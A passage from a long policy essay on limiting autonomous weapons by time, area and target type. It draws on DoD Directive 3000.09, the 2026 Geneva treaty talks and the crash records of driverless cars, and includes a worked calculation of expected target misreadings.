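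A worked example shows how the farm engineers narrow a specification. They begin with a machine that will till any field in Europe, day or night, in dry weather, and then imagine scenarios that might defeat it:

1. A field in the Austrian foothills leads them to exclude slopes steeper than 10 per cent. Snow on the ground leads to another exclusion.
2. Somebody very tall stands at the edge of a field, partly hidden by crop residue. The imagined software might take that person for a tree, so the engineers exclude people over two metres tall.
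3. Dense fog leads to a minimum visibility of 50 metres. Gathering data for all of Europe looks too complex, so they restrict the machine to Germany.

Steps like these would suit a weapon programme well, except for the exclusion of tall people. Excluding them makes the specification consistent but doesn't keep them out of the field. If a tall person walks in, the machine is outside its ODD and may not detect this, and the person is in as much danger as before. In a second example, on harvesting wheat, Felske and colleagues first allow people in the field only inside machinery. They then accept that nobody can effectively keep walkers and spectators out, and add people to the ODD, which means the designers have to build a machine that copes with them.

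Weapon designers would face the same choice over civilians. "No civilians present" is an acceptable condition for a stretch of open sea that a navy is watching. For a district where people live, it would transfer the risk from the designer to the residents, because the district would not meet the condition under which the weapon is supposed to work properly.

The farm examples show that engineers can keep the logic of an ODD while replacing most of its contents, although they are illustrations on paper and involve no enemy. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes extending ODDs to AI systems in general and includes security and defence among the applications.

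### How many vehicles a munition would misread

Limits on area and duration matter because they control how many chances a weapon has to make a mistake. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the size of this effect.

Suppose the munition inspects every civilian vehicle in its area once and mistakes it for a missile launcher with probability *p*. The area is *A* square kilometres and holds *d* civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start. Another *r* arrive per square kilometre per hour, and the search lasts *T* hours. The munition then inspects *A* × *d* vehicles that were there at the start and *A* × *r* × *T* that came later, so:

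*expected misreadings = p × A × (d + rT)*

Let *p* be 0.001, or one vehicle in a thousand, with *d* = 2 and *r* = 6.

| Area | Duration | Vehicles inspected | Expected misreadings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km | 30 minutes | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 sq km | 4 hours | 260 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 100 sq km | 30 minutes | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 sq km | 4 hours | 2,600 | 2.6 | 93% |

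The sensor is equally good in every row, but it will probably misread nothing in the smallest mission and almost certainly misread something in the largest. SIPRI argues that longer times and wider areas generally make the consequences of using an autonomous weapon less predictable. The higher chance of a misreading in larger missions is one reason.

A commander can also start with an acceptable number of expected misreadings and calculate how long the munition may search. If the limit is 0.1, the munition may search 10 square kilometres for up to 80 minutes. Above 50 square kilometres, even the shortest search would exceed the limit because of the vehicles already in the area. A shorter search therefore cannot always compensate for a larger area, and an order that limits only time or only area may achieve little.

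Not every misreading leads to a wrongful engagement, because a munition with one warhead can hit only one vehicle and may find a real launcher first. For a single munition, the last column is the better guide, though it is still an upper estimate. For a gun or a large group of munitions, the expected number matters more.

The formula depends on assumptions that a real mission could break in several ways:

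- *One inspection each.* If the munition passes over a vehicle ten times and the errors are independent, the chance of misreading it rises almost tenfold. If the cause is the vehicle's shape, further passes make little difference, because the munition makes the same mistake or none.
- *Independent errors.* If a whole convoy of identical crane lorries fools the sensor, one bad day may produce twenty misreadings after months with none. The average can stay the same while the worst case becomes much worse.
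- *A constant p.* Dusk, dust or an unfamiliar make of lorry could raise *p* to 0.01. The smallest mission would then have the same expected misreadings as the third row of the table.
- *Steady arrivals.* People flee from fighting. If *r* rose to 60, the smallest mission would expect 0.32 misreadings instead of 0.05.
- *Arrivals in proportion to area.* Vehicles that drive in from outside have to cross the boundary, and a square with ten times the area has only about 3.2 times the boundary. If all arrivals came that way, the largest mission would expect about 1.0 misreadings rather than 2.6.
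- *Complete coverage.* A slow munition can't inspect everything in 100 square kilometres, so the formula overstates its mistakes there.

An enemy who wants the munition to hit the wrong vehicle can also raise *p*, and an average from peacetime tests won't account for that. The formula is better for comparing two missions with the same weapon than for predicting casualties.

### The case for bounds

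Schraagen gives the most general argument for limiting weapons in this way, based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Simon held that people have too little memory and attention to choose rationally among all their options, so they build a simplified model of the situation and choose sensibly within it. Schraagen calls the machine equivalent "bounded autonomy". A system can act by itself only in relation to a simplified model of the world, and only as well as that model fits the world.

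Schraagen then distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". *Platform autonomy* is the weapon's ability to select and engage targets after activation. *Mission autonomy* is the decision about the weapon's task and the conditions and constraints it operates under. Despite the name, people make this decision, and hundreds may take part, from designers and testers to the staff who plan the attack. Schraagen therefore concludes that people can keep control of a weapon even though it selects individual targets.

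The philosopher Linda Eggert objects, in a chapter of the same book, that control before activation doesn't prove that control afterwards is unnecessary. Schraagen answers that supervisors often keep some control, and that anyone who wants more control over a weapon like Harpy must distrust either its target criteria or its testing. Schraagen thinks that if a weapon picks targets in ways its programmers can't explain, the testing was inadequate and commanders should refuse to use it.

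This answer works for a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, but not for one that behaves exactly as its testers reported. The hypothetical munition's makers know that it misreads one vehicle in a thousand, but over 100 square kilometres it will still probably misread a civilian vehicle. The commander also could not have learned from any test that a bus would stop beside the launcher after take-off. Schraagen accepts elsewhere in the chapter that test conditions may not match those of use, and that outside routine situations a commander decides with fundamentally incomplete knowledge. Eggert's objection therefore still holds, although tight bounds reduce how much can go wrong after activation.

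In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan define an operating envelope as the conditions under which "we expect the system to perform in expected ways". They argue that testers should map this envelope as well as measure accuracy and safety, because weapons based on machine learning are brittle. Such a weapon may work well in the circumstances it was trained for and fail unpredictably elsewhere. Its operators may find it hard to tell when it has left those circumstances, so testers need to find the boundary before the weapon is used in an attack.

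The boundary may be somewhere nobody anticipated. Davidovic and Regan give the example of software that recognises objects well in one climate or region but not in another. They want new environments to trigger new tests, but admit that it is often difficult to say what counts as new. They also discuss "shadow testing", in which the software runs in the real setting and records what it would have done, but has no means of doing it. Flights with a disabled warhead over the intended area would give local estimates of *p*, *d* and *r* for the misreading calculation.

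Research on more complicated military software supports the same conclusion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. It found that the record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims, including claims about a "bounded mission envelope", remain possible if the methods mature. The paper covers AI agents that advise commanders and change as they accumulate memory, so its findings only partly apply to a simple munition. One proposal that does apply is that test evidence should expire under defined conditions. A munition's design limits could lapse, for example, after a software update or when the enemy fields a new type of lorry.

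Commercial and military pressure favours wider envelopes. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and environment. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes proposals to use it beyond the narrow conditions of air defence, in ground operations and cities, and warns that such software is not reliably predictable outside its training conditions. In the calculation, moving from open sea to a city raises *d* and *r* enormously and makes *p* much harder to know.

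### Whether a bound says anything about the choice within it

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that limiting where and when a weapon operates does not make it better at identifying targets. Suppose two munitions are confined to the same 10 square kilometres for the same half-hour, and each encounters 50 vehicles. If one misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand and the other one in ten, the expected number of errors is 0.05 for the first and five for the second. Both would comply with an order that specified only time and place.

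The complaint is correct about geofences and timers. It is weaker against an ODD, which concerns the conditions in which a system works, not only those in which someone has allowed it to run. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines an ODD as a set of pairs, each made up of a context and the system's performance in it, and includes only pairs in which the performance meets the requirements. If the requirement were at most one misreading in a thousand, the worse munition would have no ODD in that area.

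That makes the requirement, which somebody has to choose, as important as the boundary. Davidovic and Regan suggest comparing the weapon with the people or simpler systems that could do the same job in the same conditions. If a crew watching a video feed would misread one vehicle in 500, using the better munition halves the expected mistakes, but if the crew would misread only one in 5,000, using it multiplies the expected mistakes by five.

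Bounds also make it practical to measure how accurately a weapon selects targets. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no errors, a common statistical rule puts the true error rate below 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that *p* is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 inspections of civilian vehicles without a mistake. If the munition performs differently by day and night, in three seasons and on four kinds of terrain, there are 24 combinations, and testing each one separately would take about 72,000 inspections. A munition restricted to summer daylight over farmland would need only about 3,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that test cases for AI systems have to cover all the essential scenarios within the design, though nobody can list every situation. Any affordable set of tests will cover a smaller share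 of a wider domain.

Osborne and Hawkins would still consider the domain insufficient by itself. They want designers to specify also what the system can do and the sequences of events it will go through, because hazards arise from the combination of all three. A shuttle's front sensor failure is more dangerous at a pedestrian crossing than on an empty straight. Similarly, a fault in a munition's heat sensor is harmless while the munition flies to the search area but may be deadly once it begins its dive.

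Even a thorough specification measures the weapon's choice of target only by whether it recognised the object correctly, for example as a missile launcher. A soldier who correctly recognises a launcher may still hold fire because its crew seems to be surrendering. SIPRI points out that a weapon which attacks whenever sensor data match its target profile removes that discretion, unless a supervisor has the time and means to intervene. Programming the munition to recognise a white flag would help only when the crew had one to show.

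## Limits on time, area and target types in military policy and treaty talks

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires the department's autonomous weapons to work within limits of time and area. The directive does not use the term "operational design domain", but some of its clauses describe a weapon's design limits and others describe the limits a commander authorises. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about whether to put rules for these weapons into a treaty.

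### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the directive covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and weapons that an operator steers by hand, so any time limit on a mine has to come from elsewhere, such as the self-destruction rules in Amended Protocol II.

The Department of Defense sets three performance requirements. Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

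1. function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures
2. complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend
3. be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

Under the first requirement, somebody has to play an enemy who sees what the weapon does and changes tactics, because trying it against cooperative targets on a test range isn't enough. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as software errors and human mistakes, so a weapon that attacks a decoy may have failed even if every component worked. SAE International's definition of an ODD has nothing comparable.

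The second requirement comes closest to the authorised limits described in the previous section. The hardest part to meet is that the weapon must "complete" the engagement within its limits. Suppose a commander gives a munition 30 minutes, and after 29 and a half it spots a missile launcher 3.6 kilometres away. At 60 metres per second, it would need a minute to reach the launcher and would strike 30 seconds late. The directive requires a weapon in that position to end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing, so a timer that only stopped the search at 30 minutes would not be enough.

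The area limit is fairly new. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, points out in the commentary *Noteworthy* that the old text limited only time. He concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

He is right, but the directive sets no maximum search area or time. A munition that searched 100 square kilometres for four hours would comply if its commander intended that, although under the invented figures used earlier it would have a 93 per cent chance of misreading at least one civilian vehicle. Testers also can't check a weapon against a commander's intention unless someone has expressed that intention in numbers.

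The third requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the department defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That definition is sensible for a gun that protects a ship, since the gun has to fire to do so. But somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and Scharre expects this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be.

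All three requirements depend on the phrase "provide sufficient confidence". The 2012 directive used "ensure", and Scharre calls the new wording softer. It is also more accurate, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave. However, "ensure" gave reviewers clear grounds to reject a weapon whose testers had doubts. Reviewers now have to decide how much doubt to accept, and the directive doesn't give a figure.

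### Target types and the approval of new weapons

The clause on time and area doesn't mention target types. They matter mainly in the rules about who has to approve a weapon.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. The exemption covers a Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles, for example. A gun that selected people as targets would need senior approval, but the directive does not forbid it.

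Limiting a weapon to one type of target doesn't make it semi-autonomous. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is a class and doesn't count as such a group. A munition programmed to attack any radar of one model still selects its own targets.

Under the directive, approval covers a weapon only for certain conditions. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. For example, if officials had approved a munition for attacking missile launchers on farmland, a version for attacking tanks in cities would need a new review. This rule is the closest the directive comes to a written ODD, although the meaning of "substantially"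 is open to dispute.

After a weapon is approved, the services must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, and the senior commanders who run operations must use it in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. The second duty in effect bars commanders from exceeding the design limits.

The senior reviews have gaps. Before development, officials must verify that the design can complete engagements within the intended time and area. The later review, before fielding, includes checks on realistic testing, training and the law, but it doesn't repeat that one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. The limits would still apply, but no senior official would have verified that the weapon could keep to them.

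### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum addresses the order to the "Secretary of War" because the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. No updated text had been found by late November 2026, though the department may have issued one.

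The memorandum defines "reliability" as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and "robustness" as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". An engineer could read these as good behaviour inside an ODD and tolerable behaviour outside it, and the memorandum calls for both. It also tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and whoever revises the directive will have to decide which of its reviews count as unnecessary barriers.

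A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a rushed update. Gallego reads the existing directive as requiring weapons to be "geographically delimited in use", to allow for termination and to resist manipulation. He argues that an adversary could make a hastily fielded weapon kill allied troops or local civilians to get the host country to restrict or expel American forces. On this argument, the Pentagon has a strategic reason to keep the limits, beyond concern for civilians.

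Other changes in 2026 have shortened reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the order, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services can review it again for that use only if a significant change has made it riskier.

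Reusing a review saves time and does no harm if the new use is the same. But "defending a base against drones" could describe a gun in an empty desert or one beside a town, where stray rounds would land on houses. A written specification of the conditions the first review covered would show whether that review applied to the new site. The order does not change the existing rules for operating these weapons.

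The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The April 2026 text envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing those in which a human initiates them, a change informally described as moving from a human *in* the loop to a human *on* the loop.

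Officials have kept using the older phrase. One told the news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Taken literally, this means that a person approves each shot. But the directive doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop", and it sets out how the department may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgment entirely before launch, by setting the time, area and targets.

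### Who sets the limits and who enforces them

Cars and weapons differ less in how people write down the limits than in what happens when a machine exceeds them.

| | Automated cars | US autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The maker defines the ODD; regulators may narrow it, as with the 130 km/h cap on automated lane keeping | Developers and senior reviewers settle the design limits; a commander authorises narrower ones for each use |
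| Who checks them? | The car at Levels 3 and 4, the driver at Levels 1 and 2; outside regulators before or after sale | The weapon or its operator during use; officials of the same department beforehand |
| What follows a breach? | Recalls, suspended permits and damages, often in public | The weapon must end the engagement or get operator input; the directive sets no penalty |

Car regulators are at least separate from the companies they regulate. The suspension of Cruise's permit, Tesla's Autopilot recall and the Miami jury's award were imperfect remedies, but outsiders could follow and criticise each case.

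The department that wants a weapon also reviews it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. That could mean that no weapon had needed the review, officials had avoided it, or reviews had taken place in secret. The public can't tell which, and Human Rights Watch argues for more transparency partly for that reason.

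The department has good reason to keep the conditions in which a munition fails secret, because an enemy could exploit them, whereas a carmaker loses little by announcing that a feature doesn't work in snow. The department could still publish how many weapons it had reviewed, approved and rejected without describing any of them.

In an October 2026 audit, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. It asked about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, a 2021 memo that is separate from Directive 3000.09 and has less authority. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know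 whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

The answers about monitoring are worrying, even though they come from only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. Conditions change after a weapon enters service, and someone has to notice when they no longer match those in the tests. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three of those posts by February.

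Suppliers could in principle be a further check. A carmaker can write software that prevents a driver from switching on a feature outside its ODD, and an AI company might try to restrict military customers by contract. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action in early 2026 against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

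The military's case is understandable, because commanders don't want a supplier to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But a supplier may know better than anyone where its software becomes unreliable. Suppliers that can't enforce a limit can still document it, and the reviewers can include it in the design limits.

### Three kinds of control

The directive concentrates on what the weapon does. The 2020 report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a wider view and divides the possible controls into three kinds:

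- *Controls on the weapon's parameters* limit its target types, how long it runs and how far it can go, and may include a way to deactivate itself.
- *Controls on the environment* change or choose the place, for example by keeping civilians out with fences and warnings, or by using the weapon only where there are none.
- *Controls through human supervision* give a person the information, time and means to intervene.

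The invented munition shows why a commander would want more than one kind of control. If jamming cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer supervise the munition, but an onboard clock still ends the mission after 30 minutes. If villagers drive into the search area, the clock doesn't protect them, but an operator with a working camera might call off the attack. A cordon could have kept the villagers out, but few armies can cordon off 10 square kilometres of enemy territory.

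Directive 3000.09 covers the first kind best and addresses the third through its rules on displays, controls and operator input. It covers the second least, with only a reference to "environmental" constraints and a requirement that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. An ODD has the same weakness, because it can list "no pedestrians" as a condition but does not keep pedestrians out.

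The Red Cross built on this work in its 2021 position. It asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, and to restrict all others. The restrictions would cover target types, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and supervision. The Red Cross still called for both bans in its November 2026 statement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

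The two schemes differ most over who chooses the limits. Under the American directive, the commander's intentions determine the time and area, and the weapon must operate within them. The Red Cross wants the law to require governments to restrict the weapon, so a commander who intended an unlimited search would be in breach even before anything went wrong.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

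Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, a group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument to regulate these weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Neither the experts nor the conference settled whether the instrument should be legally binding.

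The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

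The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states, voting in a committee of the UN General Assembly, had called for negotiations. That is more states than are party to the convention, but decisions in Geneva still require consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because the parties now have a mandate to work out an instrument, not just discuss one.

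The expert group will have to decide how precise any limits should be. Amended Protocol II could set fixed deadlines because the mines it covers stay where they land. A single time limit would suit flying munitions badly. An hour might be harmless over a stretch of ocean that a navy has been watching but reckless over a city, and a limit short enough for the city would make the weapon useless at sea. It may be more practical to require commanders to set and record limits on time, area and target type before every attack. Investigators could then compare what the weapon did with what its commander had authorised, much as crash investigators compare a car's data with its ODD.

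Such a rule could help even without legal force. J3016 is voluntary, yet carmakers and regulators around the world use its vocabulary. If armed forces adopted a common form for recording limits, they could compare weapons, write requirements into contracts and tell allies what a munition flying overhead was allowed to attack. A voluntary form would not restrain a government that chose not to fill it in.

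### Whether limits are enough

Those who think that limits suffice point out that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. They argue that a commander can judge whether an attack is lawful before launch if the commander knows how the weapon behaves, confines it to a short time and a watched area, and has good reason to think that only lawful targets there will match its target profile. The Pentagon's policy rests on similar reasoning. The strongest example is a gun that shoots at missiles over open water, because banning it would endanger sailors without making any civilian safer.

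Most campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons would not ban that gun. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Its list is close to the Red Cross's, so the dispute is about those two types of weapons.

A ban on unpredictable weapons follows from requiring design limits, because engineers can't state those limits if they can't predict what a weapon will do in given conditions. A commander could still limit the damage by confining the weapon to 10 square kilometres for half an hour, but nobody could estimate how many mistakes it would make within those limits. The American directive should also exclude such a weapon, since it could not be relied on to "function as anticipated". People still disagree about how much uncertainty is too much, and whether an international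 rule or the Pentagon's own reviewers should decide.

Weapons that target people are a harder case for limits on time and area. These limits reduce the number of people such a weapon encounters, but they don't help it distinguish a soldier from a farmer or recognize that a soldier has surrendered, which would make an attack unlawful. A fenced and guarded strip could keep civilians out for as long as the fence held, but a soldier who surrendered inside it would still match the target profile. Some opponents also argue that a machine should never select a human being to kill, however accurate it is, and no limit on time or place can address that objection.

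The UN human rights office warns that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly acquire them. Authorised limits work only in an organisation whose members obey them, and a gang could set the weapon's timer to its maximum. A ban wouldn't stop a determined group from building its own weapons, but it should leave fewer factory-made ones to buy or steal.

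This argument is persuasive even if one trusts the American military to set careful limits, because the same type of weapon would be on sale to less careful buyers. The directive's exemptions for lethal weapons that select their own targets cover only those that target equipment, which suggests that the Pentagon also regards targeting people as a separate matter. The Pentagon would require senior officials to approve a weapon that targets people, while the Red Cross would forbid it.

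## What driverless cars show about failures inside the permitted conditions

Limits on time, area and target type protect people only if the weapon works well inside them. The public can't check this, because armed forces seldom publish weapon failures. Driverless taxis offer the closest public record. Their operators keep them within set districts and conditions, and US regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021.

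Cummings, the former fighter pilot who studies how people work with machines, applied that record to weapons in a February 2026 analysis for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She expects weapons that use AI to fail in the same ways as the cars. Crash-rate figures published since then show that the largest driverless service injures people much less often than human drivers.

### Four kinds of crash

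Cummings sorts 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California into four categories. The last column of this table is an inference about the hypothetical munition that searches for missile launchers.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happens on the road | Possible counterpart in the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind runs into it | It attacks a crane lorry |
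| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another road user does something the software failed to predict | A bus pulls up beside the launcher during the dive |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into floodwater | It attacks without detecting people beside the target |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre | It dives from the side on which a near miss would hit a house |

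Engineers call the false detections "phantom braking". The cause is uncertain. There is some evidence that shadows contribute, and a low sun may also blind the sensors. Cummings says there is no known way to prevent the false detections.

She puts the Cruise crash among the unexpected actions, because another car had thrown the woman into the taxi's path. The earlier *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives a simpler example. A lorry driver backed up slowly to get more room, expecting the vehicle behind to back up too. That vehicle was a driverless shuttle, which couldn't reverse, and the two collided.

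A false detection can be mild in one machine and deadly in another. A car that brakes for a shadow will often cause only a dented bumper, so its maker can reasonably accept some false detections to avoid missing a pedestrian. A munition that mistakes a lorry for a launcher may kill the lorry's driver, while one that overlooks a real launcher has usually just wasted a flight, so designers of munitions should require more certainty before the weapon acts. A gun that defends a ship is more like the car, because overlooking a missile could sink the ship.

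According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes. The categories that account for 83 per cent of the crashes emerged once the cars were in real traffic. She also writes that researchers have long known sensors can detect obstacles that don't exist, so engineers probably knew about this fault but underestimated how often it would lead to a crash. Weapon testers could also underestimate how often a known fault will cause a failure.

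### How far the crash shares can be trusted

Cummings doesn't say how many crashes she counted, so the precision of the shares is unknown. If she counted 100, for example, the 50 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Her chart gives the year as 2023, but the slides for her talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, label the California crash data 2022–2023.

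The sample probably also includes many Cruise crashes. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 54 driverless crashes nationwide in 2023 that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation that October, had 38.

The word "possible" in the largest category matters because a report that one vehicle hit another from behind doesn't show what the front vehicle's software had detected. Cummings is suspicious because rear-end crashes make up about 50 per cent of the self-driving cars' crashes but only about 30 per cent of human drivers'. But one kind of crash can make up a larger share of the total and still happen less often. In the IIHS data, two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended the car made up 20 per cent of crashes for Waymo, the largest operator,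 and 11 per cent for human drivers. Yet Waymo's cars had 40 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile, with an uncertainty range from 65 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. The share was high because Waymo's cars had so few crashes of other kinds.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crash reports from every operator. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle in front. Jang found no sign that abrupt braking explained this, because among cars struck from behind, automated cars were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52 per cent against 65 per cent). That is weak evidence, since a car hit while braking hard is still moving. Phantom braking remains a plausible cause of some of these crashes, but nobody has shown that it caused half of them.

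### The school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing while children get on or off. In October 2025 the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Washington Times describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, alleged that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times.

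Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's schools reported that its cars passed school buses at least three more times after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, which would in effect have narrowed its authorised limits, but Waymo declined because it considered the new software sufficient. Its chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

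NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes another pass on 12 January 2026, on a dry road in clear daylight. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

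Nothing in the account suggests that the car was outside its ODD. School buses are routine in city traffic, so excluding them from the ODD on paper would be like the farm engineers excluding tall people. Waymo had to make its cars handle buses correctly or keep the cars off those streets at school times.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars have also had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers around them. A comparison by Waymo and another by the IIHS support this.

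| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (79–85%) | 81% fewer (68–89%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85–99%) | Not reported separately |
| All crashes that a reasonable person would report to police | Not a headline figure | 68% fewer (60–75%) |

The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. Those in the Waymo column are approximated from Waymo's published counts, with the human crash rate taken as exact. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

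Waymo has the most to gain from its own figures, but it uses crash reports that anyone can download, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and reports the largest reduction at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent).

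The IIHS study is independent but had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Its three researchers had to judge subjectively, from written descriptions, whether a person would have reported each crash. The result also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

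Neither comparison shows that the cars match a careful, sober driver, because the human figures include drunk and distracted people. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

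Even with these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving. Cummings's categories are compatible with this evidence because they describe how the cars crash, not how often, and a machine that fails in ways its designers didn't expect can still do better than the people it replaces.

Waymo is the only company whose driverless crash rate can be calculated. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

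### Remote human help

Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. She says no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote staff who either interpret a scene for the car and instruct it or drive it from a remote cockpit. On this view, the good crash rates are those of "human-assisted driving".

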